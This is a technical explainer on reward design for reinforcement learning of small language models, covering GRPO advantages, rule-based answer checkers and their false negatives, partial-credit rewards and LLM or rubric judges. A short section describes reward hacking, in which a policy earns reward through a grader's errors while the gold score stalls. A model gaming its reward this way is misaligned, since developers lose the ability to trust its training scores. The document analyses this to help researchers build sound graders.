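# Rule-based rewards and LLM-judge rewards for training small language models with reinforcement learning

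## How a reward trains a small language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a grader gives the response a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method needs only some way to tell better answers from worse ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to train a model after its initial training on text, needs good answers for the model to imitate.

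The grader can be a short program that, for example, compares the last number in a response with an answer key or runs a generated function against unit tests. The reward it computes is called a rule-based reward. The grader can also be a second language model, called an LLM judge, that reads the response and returns a verdict. Programs cost little to run and always give the same response the same reward, but they only work for tasks with checkable answers. LLM judges can grade nearly any task, though they cost more to run and make errors of their own. The choice of grader matters a lot for small models, those with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, because many groups can afford to train them and they often start out bad at the task.

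The policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. The verifier is the program or model that checks whether a response is correct.

### One training step

Most of the experiments on small models use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network to predict how well a response will score, and this network is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO drops the extra network and compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

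1. The policy writes a group of rollouts to each prompt in a batch. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 per question; DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts per step.
2. The grader gives every rollout a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse than its group the rollout scored:

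   advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

4. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. All tokens of a rollout share one advantage. Clipping limits how far a single update can push a token's probability, and a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, holds the policy near its starting point.

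Suppose the policy answers one arithmetic problem eight times and the grader accepts three of the answers. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each rejected one gets −0.375/0.484, about −0.77. If the grader had accepted only one answer, that answer would have received about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

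If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero because each reward equals the mean. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update except the KL penalty, whether all eight rollouts failed or all succeeded. Bay and Yearick (2026) generalized this result for 0/1 rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They proved that, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, a prompt's update equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between its accepted and rejected rollouts. With k of G rollouts accepted, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the rollouts are accepted and zero when all or none are.

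Unanimous groups, in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, are common. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a model at the top of the small range. At eight rollouts per problem, 44% of the problems would give no signal. At 64 rollouts, 17% still would, partly because the model always solved or never solved 11% of the problems. These figures are for a frozen model, and the share changes during training as the policy improves.

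Some variants of GRPO address this arithmetic. DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, which requires extra generation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation and a correction for response length, and tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The division matters most when successes are rare. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing it makes the advantages almost three times smaller when one rollout in eight succeeds.

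The formula uses only the relative differences between rewards in a group, so training doesn't change if a judge scores every rollout two points too high or uses a 0–10 scale instead of 0–1. The formula also magnifies small differences. If a judge gives seven equally bad rollouts 0.70 and an eighth 0.71, the eighth receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

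### The kinds of grader

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, classifies verifiers by what they compare a response with. This classification is useful because someone has to produce the comparison material before training can start.

| Grader | Input for each verdict | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Response, plus an answer key, unit tests or a checkable constraint | The key, tests or constraint, and the program |
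| Reference-based judge | Prompt, response and reference answer | Reference answers and a judge model |
| Reference-free judge | Prompt and response | A judge model |
| Rubric judge | Prompt, response and a list of weighted criteria | A rubric for each prompt and a judge model |
| Trained reward model | Prompt and response | Many labelled or compared responses to train it on |

A rule usually returns 0 or 1. A rubric judge grades each criterion separately and adds up the weighted results, so a response can get partial credit. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues for these finer scores because a single correct-or-incorrect verdict can't show that a response met some of a prompt's requirements and missed others.

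The trained reward model is the oldest of these sources of reward in language-model training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how early researchers collected human preferences between pairs of responses, trained a model to predict them, and used its output as the reward, first for continuing and summarising text and then for general assistants. PPO was the standard algorithm. GRPO was also first used with a trained reward model, by the DeepSeekMath team, even though mathematics has answers that a program can check.

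In November 2024, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training with programmatic rewards. The method keeps the existing training objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with constraints that code can test. RLVR brought modest gains to the 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been through two earlier stages of training. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set.

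DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and made the approach famous. Its first version, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards for the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 as a precursor of such reasoning models. The full R1 model also trained with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, because no program can check those qualities.

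RLVR was appealing because it used exact checks. Researchers now also apply it to medicine, science and open-ended writing. Gupta and Joshi describe how verification in these areas depends on rubrics and LLM judges, so RLVR increasingly relies on checks that are inexact.

### Two ways to be wrong

A grader that returns accept or reject can make two kinds of error. Take an invented grader and 1,000 rollouts, of which 400 are correct:

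| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response (400) | 320 true positives | 80 false negatives |
| Wrong response (600) | 30 false positives | 570 true negatives |

A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects, and a false positive is a wrong response that it accepts. Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, here 320 of 400, or 80%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 320 of 350, or 91%. A strict grader tends to have high precision and low recall, as rule-based graders usually do, while a lenient one tends towards the opposite.

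Both errors carry over into the advantages. Suppose a fourth answer in the earlier group of eight was also correct, but written in a form the grader could not match. That rollout receives an advantage of −0.77, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. An accurate grader would have accepted four of the eight answers and given this rollout an advantage of +1.00.

All these quantities depend on how "correct" is defined, and Gupta and Joshi note that this definition is a choice. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, and a program that checks only the final answer will accept all such answers.

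### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Training raises the probability of whatever the grader accepts, including its false positives. Reward hacking means earning reward through the grader's errors instead of by doing the intended task, and it requires no intent. If a phrase or layout happens to win undeserved reward, rollouts that contain it get positive advantages, the policy produces it more often, and further updates strengthen it.

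Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy score, the reward used in training, keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls. The gold score comes from a more trusted grader that training never uses, such as human experts or a held-out test. Detecting over-optimisation requires both scores, because the proxy score rises just as it would in a healthy run.

In the Tülu 3 experiments, Lambert and colleagues found what they call over-optimisation even with a programmatic reward. When they weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting model, and its average score across the whole evaluation suite usually fell. Since that average includes many skills the reward never measured, some of the fall may be due to forgetting rather than exploitation of the checker.

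Reward hacking is an older and stronger concern with learned graders. DeepSeek-AI cited it as the reason for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. It also limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage, because using them for longer risked the same problem.

### Why size matters

Models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters fit on one or a few graphics processors. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on such small budgets, points out that most published results come from much larger models and clusters, and that a small budget changes which problems appear first. Within this range, most RLVR results are for models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained smaller models, with 70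 to 500 million parameters, using PPO and found that errors in the reward model could make the policy collapse. They propose that success at that size depends less on the parameter count than on a fluent starting model and a reward that separates good outputs from bad.

A small policy often does poorly at its task when training begins, so correct rollouts are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 0.8-billion-parameter model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rule-based rewards. The first gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, the second gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third added a small minimum reward for well-formed wrong answers. Within 180 steps, average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions rose from 9.2%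 to 27.1% with the exact-match reward, and to 30.5% and 30.7% with the other two. The exact-match reward produced the lowest accuracy for all three random seeds, even though it was the only one based solely on exact matches.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the cause is groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched exactly, and they sampled only five per question. By the formula above, nearly four groups in five would then score all zeros, and more if some questions are harder than others. They did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Three seeds on one model are also thin evidence for a general rule, although the same arithmetic applies to any weak policy.

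A grader's precision also falls when the policy is weak. The invented grader in the table has a recall of 80% and accepts 5% of wrong answers. If the policy solves only 40 of 1,000 problems, the grader accepts 32 correct answers and 48 wrong ones. Its precision drops from 91% to 40%, and most of the reward goes to wrong answers, although the grader has not changed. Precision measured on a strong model's outputs is therefore a poor guide to the same grader's precision in a small model's training run.

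Training a model on an exact reward can fail to improve its accuracy. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), Qwen3-4B had to query a hidden set of access rules and explain their decisions, and a program could check every explanation exactly. Reinforcement learning with this check as the reward changed the model's strategy but not its accuracy.

When the reward comes from a rule, the policy is usually the largest model in the training loop, but an LLM judge may have many times the policy's parameters. Grading can then take more computation than running the policy, though the judge may be able to solve problems that the policy cannot. Developers training a 1-billion-parameter policy have many stronger models to choose from as a judge, an option that developers of the most capable models lack.

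## Rule-based checks and the correct answers they reject

A program that grades mathematical answers usually extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing differences in spelling and layout, and compares it with the answer key. A mistake at any of these stages can make the program reject a correct response. Gupta and Joshi found that unit tests for code tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs.

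### Extracting the answer

A worked solution can contain dozens of numbers, so the program needs a convention for finding the final answer. Prompts often ask the model to put that answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command, or between a pair of tags. A regular expression (a search pattern for text) then finds it. The extractor in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last box when a response contains several, since the model may have revised its answer. It counts opening and closing braces to find where the box ends, because an answer such as `\frac{1}{2}` also contains braces.

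An extractor that accepts only boxed answers gives no reward to a correct answer written elsewhere in the response. Looser extractors try several patterns. The GSM8K extractor in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for a number after four hash marks, then a boxed number, then a number after "the answer is", and then takes the last number in the response. It failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of responses. On the harder MATH set, where the answer had to be in a box, most failures came from responses without a box, and few came from the program that parses the mathematics.

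Loose patterns can also reject correct responses. If a correct response ends with "The tickets cost 18 dollars for 3 people", an extractor that takes the last number compares 3 with the answer key and rejects it.

A small open testbed measured this trade-off on 500 responses to GSM8K problems from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, one of the smallest of the small models. The prompt asked for the final answer between tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each response and identified the answer the model had settled on. By its readings, 140 of the 500 responses were correct. In a separate check of 50 responses, its readings matched a person's on 48.

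| Extractor | Correct responses accepted (of 140) | Wrong responses accepted (of 360) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside the tags | 44 | 2 | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 |
| Last number in the response | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 135 | 57 | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 |

Strict extraction, which accepts an answer only inside the required tags, missed more than two thirds of the correct answers, almost entirely because the model had left out the tags. Accepting the right number anywhere in the response recovered nearly all of them, but it also rewarded responses that included that number in their working and then gave a wrong final answer.

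The table doesn't show which extractor makes the best reward. In the testbed, training the model on 100 problems with the last-number reward produced the lowest accuracy on 50 test problems, 32% compared with 46% and 48% for the other two rewards. These results come from one run per reward, and the ranking of the rewards changed when responses were sampled at random instead of by taking the most likely token each time.

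Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the Tülu 3 project that changing only the answer extractor can shift a model's MATH score by up to 10 points.

### Normalising and comparing

Normalisation removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces, currency signs and alternative LaTeX commands for the same fraction. Each difference needs its own rule, and if a rule is missing, the checker rejects correct answers that differ in that way.

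A rule-based checker can compare a model's answer with the answer key in three ways, each more capable than the last. String comparison accepts only identical characters, so it rejects 0.5 when the key has 1/2. Numeric comparison converts both answers to numbers and allows a small tolerance, so it accepts 0.5 for 1/2 but can't handle a formula or an interval. Symbolic comparison parses both answers with a computer-algebra program and tests whether they are mathematically equal. The checker in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* uses symbolic comparison and accepts 5.5 for 11/2.

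Symbolic comparison still fails when the equality of two answers depends on the question or on outside knowledge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". It also reports that a checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, although the problem asked for an angle.

| Stage | Answer key | Correct answer that is rejected | Cause |
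|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 18 | "18 dollars for 3 people" | The extractor takes the last number |
| Normalisation | `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | No rule removes the full stop |
| String comparison | 1/2 | 0.5 | The characters differ |
| Numeric comparison | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Neither answer is a single number |
| Symbolic comparison | 3 hours | 180 minutes | The program does not convert units |

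*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of the interval example, sorts wrongly rejected answers into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The most common class was differences in language, where the key or the response contains ordinary words. For example, the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting differences came second and notation differences third. Other rejected answers listed the same pairs of numbers as the key in a different order, or gave "w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1" where the key had "16,3,1,1".

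Some of their examples depend on how a correct answer is defined. They count 85.71 as correct when the answer key is 600/7, and 1.3% as correct when the key is 1.27%. A teacher who wanted an exact answer would reject both, and a checker that does the same arguably isn't making an error.

### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and generated two responses to each, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing them with the answer key. Two people checked 1,000 of its labels, including some on science questions, and agreed with almost all of them (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then ran three widely used open checkers on the responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the strongest models. They repeated the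 test on WebInstruct-Verified, which has questions from subjects such as physics and finance.

| Recall | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl checker | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math checker | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematical sets and at least 98% on science, so an accepted answer was almost always correct. The headline recall figures, 86% on average and 78% on Skywork-OR1, are for only the Verl checker, which matches strings and can't interpret LaTeX. The other two checkers parse LaTeX and rejected roughly half as many correct answers. On science questions, however, even the best checker rejected 42% of correct responses.

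Xu and colleagues looked at the rejected responses instead. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems from Big-Math, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed the rule-based Prime Verifier. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then regraded these and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and found one that was wrong. Since both models had to agree, the count probably misses some correct answers.

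This 38.5% is a share of the rule's rejections, not of all correct responses, so it isn't a false-negative rate. The invented grader in the previous section rejected 80 correct responses and 570 wrong ones, so 12% of its rejections were mistakes, yet it rejected 20% of all correct responses. Prime Verifier's false-negative rate is instead lower than its share of mistaken rejections, because the model solved most of the problems. If the count included all of the roughly one million responses, the rule accepted at most about 774,000, and its false-negative rate was 10% or somewhat more. That is close to the rates Huang and colleagues measured.

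For 42% of the 95,000 problems with a rejected response, at least one rejected response was correct. In one source, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

Both of these studies tested checkers on responses written by a model, so their results also depend on that model's habits. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) removes this dependence by generating the test answers mechanically. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers. Most of these are guaranteed to preserve the meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. If a checker rejects a meaning-preserving rewrite, the rejection is certain to be a false negative, so nobody has to judge these cases by hand. Xin ran four checker configurations on the rewritten answers and collected 307,420 verdicts.

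The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewrite it was designed to handle, which favours checkers designed to handle only a few kinds. The second column below applies Xin's counts to all 31,266 equivalent rewrites.

| Configuration | Accepted, within its design | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | about 87% |
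| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction (the default) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | about 42% |

The string normaliser loses its lead because it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. The bottom two rows both use Math-Verify, but with different settings, and they disagreed on half of all pairs. A developer who reports only that they trained "with Math-Verify" therefore leaves out much of what determined the reward.

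Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the rejections by Math-Verify's default configuration, which accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Half of the rewrites tested whitespace or punctuation, so the 93% partly reflects the choice of tests. But the configuration rejected 37% of those rewrites and almost none of the unreduced fractions. A few lines of code could fix many of these failures, but converting units and recognising answers written in words would take more than simple text cleanup.

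The cascade accepted every equivalent answer it could parse, but it crashed or stopped without a result on the remaining 12.7%. A training loop that gives zero reward after a crash treats these answers as wrong, and the developer may not notice this from the average reward. Logging crashes separately would show whether the comparison or the parser needs repair.

Xin's rates don't predict how many correct answers a training run would lose, because that depends on the model, and real models don't produce every rewrite equally often. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) first tested exact matching on a fixed set of rewritten answers, where it made errors about 71% of the time in English, Japanese and Chinese. They then sampled eight responses from each of three models to 80 school-level problems in each language. For Qwen3-8B, exact matching rejected 64% of the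 correct Japanese answers, 12% of the English ones and 7% of the Chinese ones.

In 307 of the 308 Japanese rejections, the model had put its answer in angle brackets, writing <18> for 18. It solved 75% of the Japanese problems, but exact matching would have put its accuracy at about 27%. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrapped their English answers in formatting marks, and exact matching rejected about a third of their correct English answers as a result. Stripping the extra characters and comparing numbers recovered between 70% and 95% of the rejected answers in each model's worst language. Exact matching accepted no wrong answers in any of these tests.

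The errors also cluster, because they follow from habits and answer types. A second audit by Xin, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), examined about 25,000 groups of rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between rule errors within a group. A checker that rejects one correct answer to a problem is therefore likely to reject other correct answers to it, which may leave the whole group with zero reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

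### Why recall falls as the policy gets stronger

Huang and colleagues found that the recall of Math-Verify depends on which model wrote the responses. It averaged 92% on responses from the two models trained for long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 32B, and was clearly higher on responses from the weaker models. They attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve, because the answers to those problems are more complicated and harder to match.

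An invented example shows how a rule's recall can fall as the policy improves. Suppose half of the problems have whole-number answers, where the rule accepts 99% of correct responses, and the other half have formulas as answers, where it accepts 80%. A weak policy solves 60% of the whole-number problems and 5% of the formula problems. Nearly all of its correct answers are whole numbers, so the rule's recall is about 98%. A stronger policy solves 95% of the whole-number problems and 70% of the formula problems. Many more of its correct answers are formulas, so the same rule's recall drops to 91%.

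The same shift can occur within a single training run as the policy improves. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult problems and compared the rule's verdicts throughout with those of the two language models they used as judges. By the end, 47% of the problems for one trained model and 51% for the other had at least one wrongly rejected rollout. They suggest that the policies were exploring answer formats the rule could not recognise. However, this count is cumulative and would have risen even with a constant error rate, so it is weak evidence that recall fell. The false-negative rate at individual steps is more informative, and it averaged about 20% of rollouts.

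These problems were unusually hard, and a small model training on school arithmetic would have far fewer correct answers rejected. Most of its correct answers are plain numbers, which all but the crudest comparisons handle well. This is one reason rule-based rewards suit small models. A developer who moves the same model to science questions loses this advantage, because correct answers there can be complicated regardless of the model's strength.

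### Format failures in small models

Small models can lose the benefit of their plainer answers at the extraction stage. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a regular expression failed to find any answer in responses to several multiple-choice tests. The failure rates on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were as follows.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
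|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 26.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 47.4% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.3% | 3.6% |

Failures are more common in small models, but the model family matters about as much as the size. Gemma-3 1B followed the format more reliably than Llama-3 8B on both tests, and Llama-3 3B did worse than Llama-3 1B on MMLU-Pro. The worst case was EuroLLM 1.7B, for which the regular expression found no answer in 66% to 99% of responses, depending on the test. These rates are upper limits on the share of responses that were correct but rejected, since many of the unreadable responses were probably wrong anyway.

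A better pattern can't recover an answer from every rejected response. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) examined cases where a program failed to parse a model's response to a clinical note. In about 20% of the failures from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the program couldn't find the structured answer, compared with 2.4% for models with 14 billion. Most of these responses repeated text endlessly. Rejecting such a response is correct, unlike rejecting a right answer because it lacks a box, which is a false negative.

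Training can remove many format failures quickly, because a policy that sometimes uses the accepted form earns more reward when it does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that rejecting correct answers because of their format mostly delays learning until the policy avoids the rejected form. In the GSM8K testbed, a reward that gave 70% of its weight to accuracy and 30% to the tags raised the use of tags from 39% to 84% within 100 steps, and accuracy rose as well. A reward that accepted the correct number anywhere lowered the use of tags from 39% to 6%. The strict extractor would have marked nearly all of that model's correct answers as wrong.

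### Partial credit

Answers in words are harder to check by rule than numbers, because a correct answer can often be worded in several ways. One alternative to better matching is to give partial reward for a near match. Jayadas and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment on search agents, changing only the reward between runs.

Their partial-credit reward is the token F1, computed on words. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of words in the reference that occur in the answer, and the reward is their harmonic mean:

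F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is "New York City" and the model answers "New York", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and the reward is 0.8. Exact match would give 0. In the version with a minimum reward, a well-formed response with no overlap earns 0.1.

Suppose four of five rollouts for this question answer "New York", "York", "Boston" and "Chicago", and the fifth runs out of space before answering. Under exact match, all five get 0, so every advantage is zero. The F1 rewards are 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, which give advantages of about +1.63, +0.72 and −0.78 for each of the other three. With the 0.1 minimum, "Boston" and "Chicago" also score above the unfinished response. Partial credit can also reward a wrong answer, since York is a different city but still earns 0.5.

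Jayadas and colleagues trained with each reward on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several facts, and tested on 51,713 questions from seven question-answering benchmarks. Six of the seven were not used in training. The table gives the average exact-match accuracy at each run's best checkpoint within the first 180 steps, the longest period that all nine runs completed.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
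|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a 0.1 minimum | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |

The exact-match reward also had the lowest average score on word overlap and on a looser test that accepts any answer containing the reference. If the three rewards were equally good, the chance that exact match would come last at all three seeds is (1/3)³, or 3.7%. The chance that any one of the three would do so is 11%.

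Much of the difference came from responses that never reached an answer. On the four benchmarks that require several facts, the policies trained on exact match left 22.8% of their responses unfinished, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Exact match gives a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, so the policy has little incentive to finish. Among finished responses that used two searches, the number at which all three groups of policies were most accurate, the exact-match policies did slightly better than the others. This comparison is only suggestive, because each policy finished a different set of questions.

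The result may depend on the length of training. Some runs continued past step 180, and at seed 44 the exact-match run recovered to 31.8% by about step 310. This was higher than F1 with the minimum, at 30.9%, but lower than plain F1, which had the best result of the study at 35.2%. Models trained with exact match may just learn more slowly. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported, which inflates all the scores, and only the gap at seed 44 is clearly larger than this inflation.

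Results for larger search agents conflict on whether partial credit helps. Jayadas and colleagues cite one comparison at 7 billion parameters in which F1 beat exact match, and another at 3 billion and above in which F1 did worse because the policy stopped giving final answers. Adding a penalty for not answering put F1 ahead. Jayadas and colleagues' own F1 runs did not collapse even without this penalty, and they don't know why some runs collapse and others don't.

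## LLM judges and learned reward models as graders

The word-overlap reward gave "York" half marks for "New York City" because it only compares words. A language model judge can use what it has learned about both cities, and it can match "180 minutes" with "3 hours" without a separate rule for units. The judge still has to return a number, and the method used to produce it can matter more than the judge's size.

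### From a response to a number

The most common method is to ask the judge for a written verdict of Yes or No. A program gives the judge a prompt containing the question, the response and any comparison material. The judge replies, sometimes after long reasoning, and the program searches the reply for the verdict and converts it to 1 or 0. As in rule-based checking, the program can fail to extract the answer. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested Rubric-RM, a pair of 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that pick the better of two responses. On science questions, the best accuracy was 67% among readable replies, but 49% when unreadable replies counted as errors.

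The program can avoid parsing by stopping the judge just before the verdict and reading the probabilities of the two possible next tokens:

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

score = σ(Δ) = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the judge gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No 0.3, Δ is 0.69 and the score is 0.67. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, Δ is 2.08 and the score is 0.89. A written verdict would most likely be Yes in both cases and would not show this difference in confidence.

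A probe reads the judge's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token and uses to predict the next one. It computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one chosen layer. Training requires labelled examples and adjusts only the weights w and the offset b, while the language model stays frozen.

A trained classifier also learns from labels, but training updates the whole network. The classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge* started as EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter model that encodes text but doesn't generate it. It was trained on about a million labelled examples, each with a question, an answer and a reference answer. It outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

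A scalar reward model is a language model whose next-token prediction layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Developers often train it on pairs of responses, so that σ(score of A − score of B) matches the probability that people prefer A. Adding 5 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. GRPO doesn't need zero to have a fixed meaning, but anyone who wants to use the model to accept or reject responses has to choose a cut-off.

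### Adding up a rubric

A rubric judge applies one of these methods to each criterion and combines the results. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and satisfaction scores s₁, s₂ and so on between 0 and 1, a common formula is:

reward = Σ |wⱼ| sⱼ ÷ Σ |wⱼ|

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault. Xie and colleagues invert such a criterion, so that s is 1 if the response avoids the fault, and use the absolute value of the weight. Suppose the question is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and a response gets the main cause right but adds a false claim.

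| Criterion | Weight | Judge's finding | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that air pressure falls with altitude | +5 | Present | 1 |
| Explains that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the air pressure | +3 | Missing | 0 |
| Claims that food cooks faster at altitude | −2 | Present | 0 |

The reward is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.5, and it would be 0.7 without the false claim. If the judge returned the probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 instead of verdicts, the reward would be (4.5 + 0.9 + 1.2)/10 = 0.66.

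A developer could also keep the minus sign and divide by the sum of the positive weights only. The response would then get (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375, or 0.625 without the false claim. For a given rubric, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a rescaling, so standard GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

The wording of a negative criterion matters more. A judge that answers Yes too readily will penalize good responses under the criterion "claims that food cooks faster" and reward bad ones under "avoids claiming that food cooks faster".

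### Judging against a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which can take some algebra but doesn't require solving the problem. Without a reference, the judge must work out what a correct answer would look like, and a small judge often can't. Grading with a rubric is between the two in difficulty, because a criterion such as the first one above already contains part of the answer.

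Huang and colleagues tested judges on the comparisons that are hardest for rules. They took responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that Math-Verify had not accepted and asked other models which ones matched the answer key. The table gives averages over the four mathematical training sets.

| Judge | Parameters | Trained to verify | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | No | 66% | 54% |
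| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B | No | 67% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B | No | 68% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | No | 84% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | No | 80% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | No | 79% | 59% |
| xVerify | 0.5B | Yes | 79% | 62% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 1.5B | Yes | 73% | 62% |
| general-verifier | 1.5B | Yes | 90% | 86% |
| xVerify | 3B | Yes | 90% | 78% |

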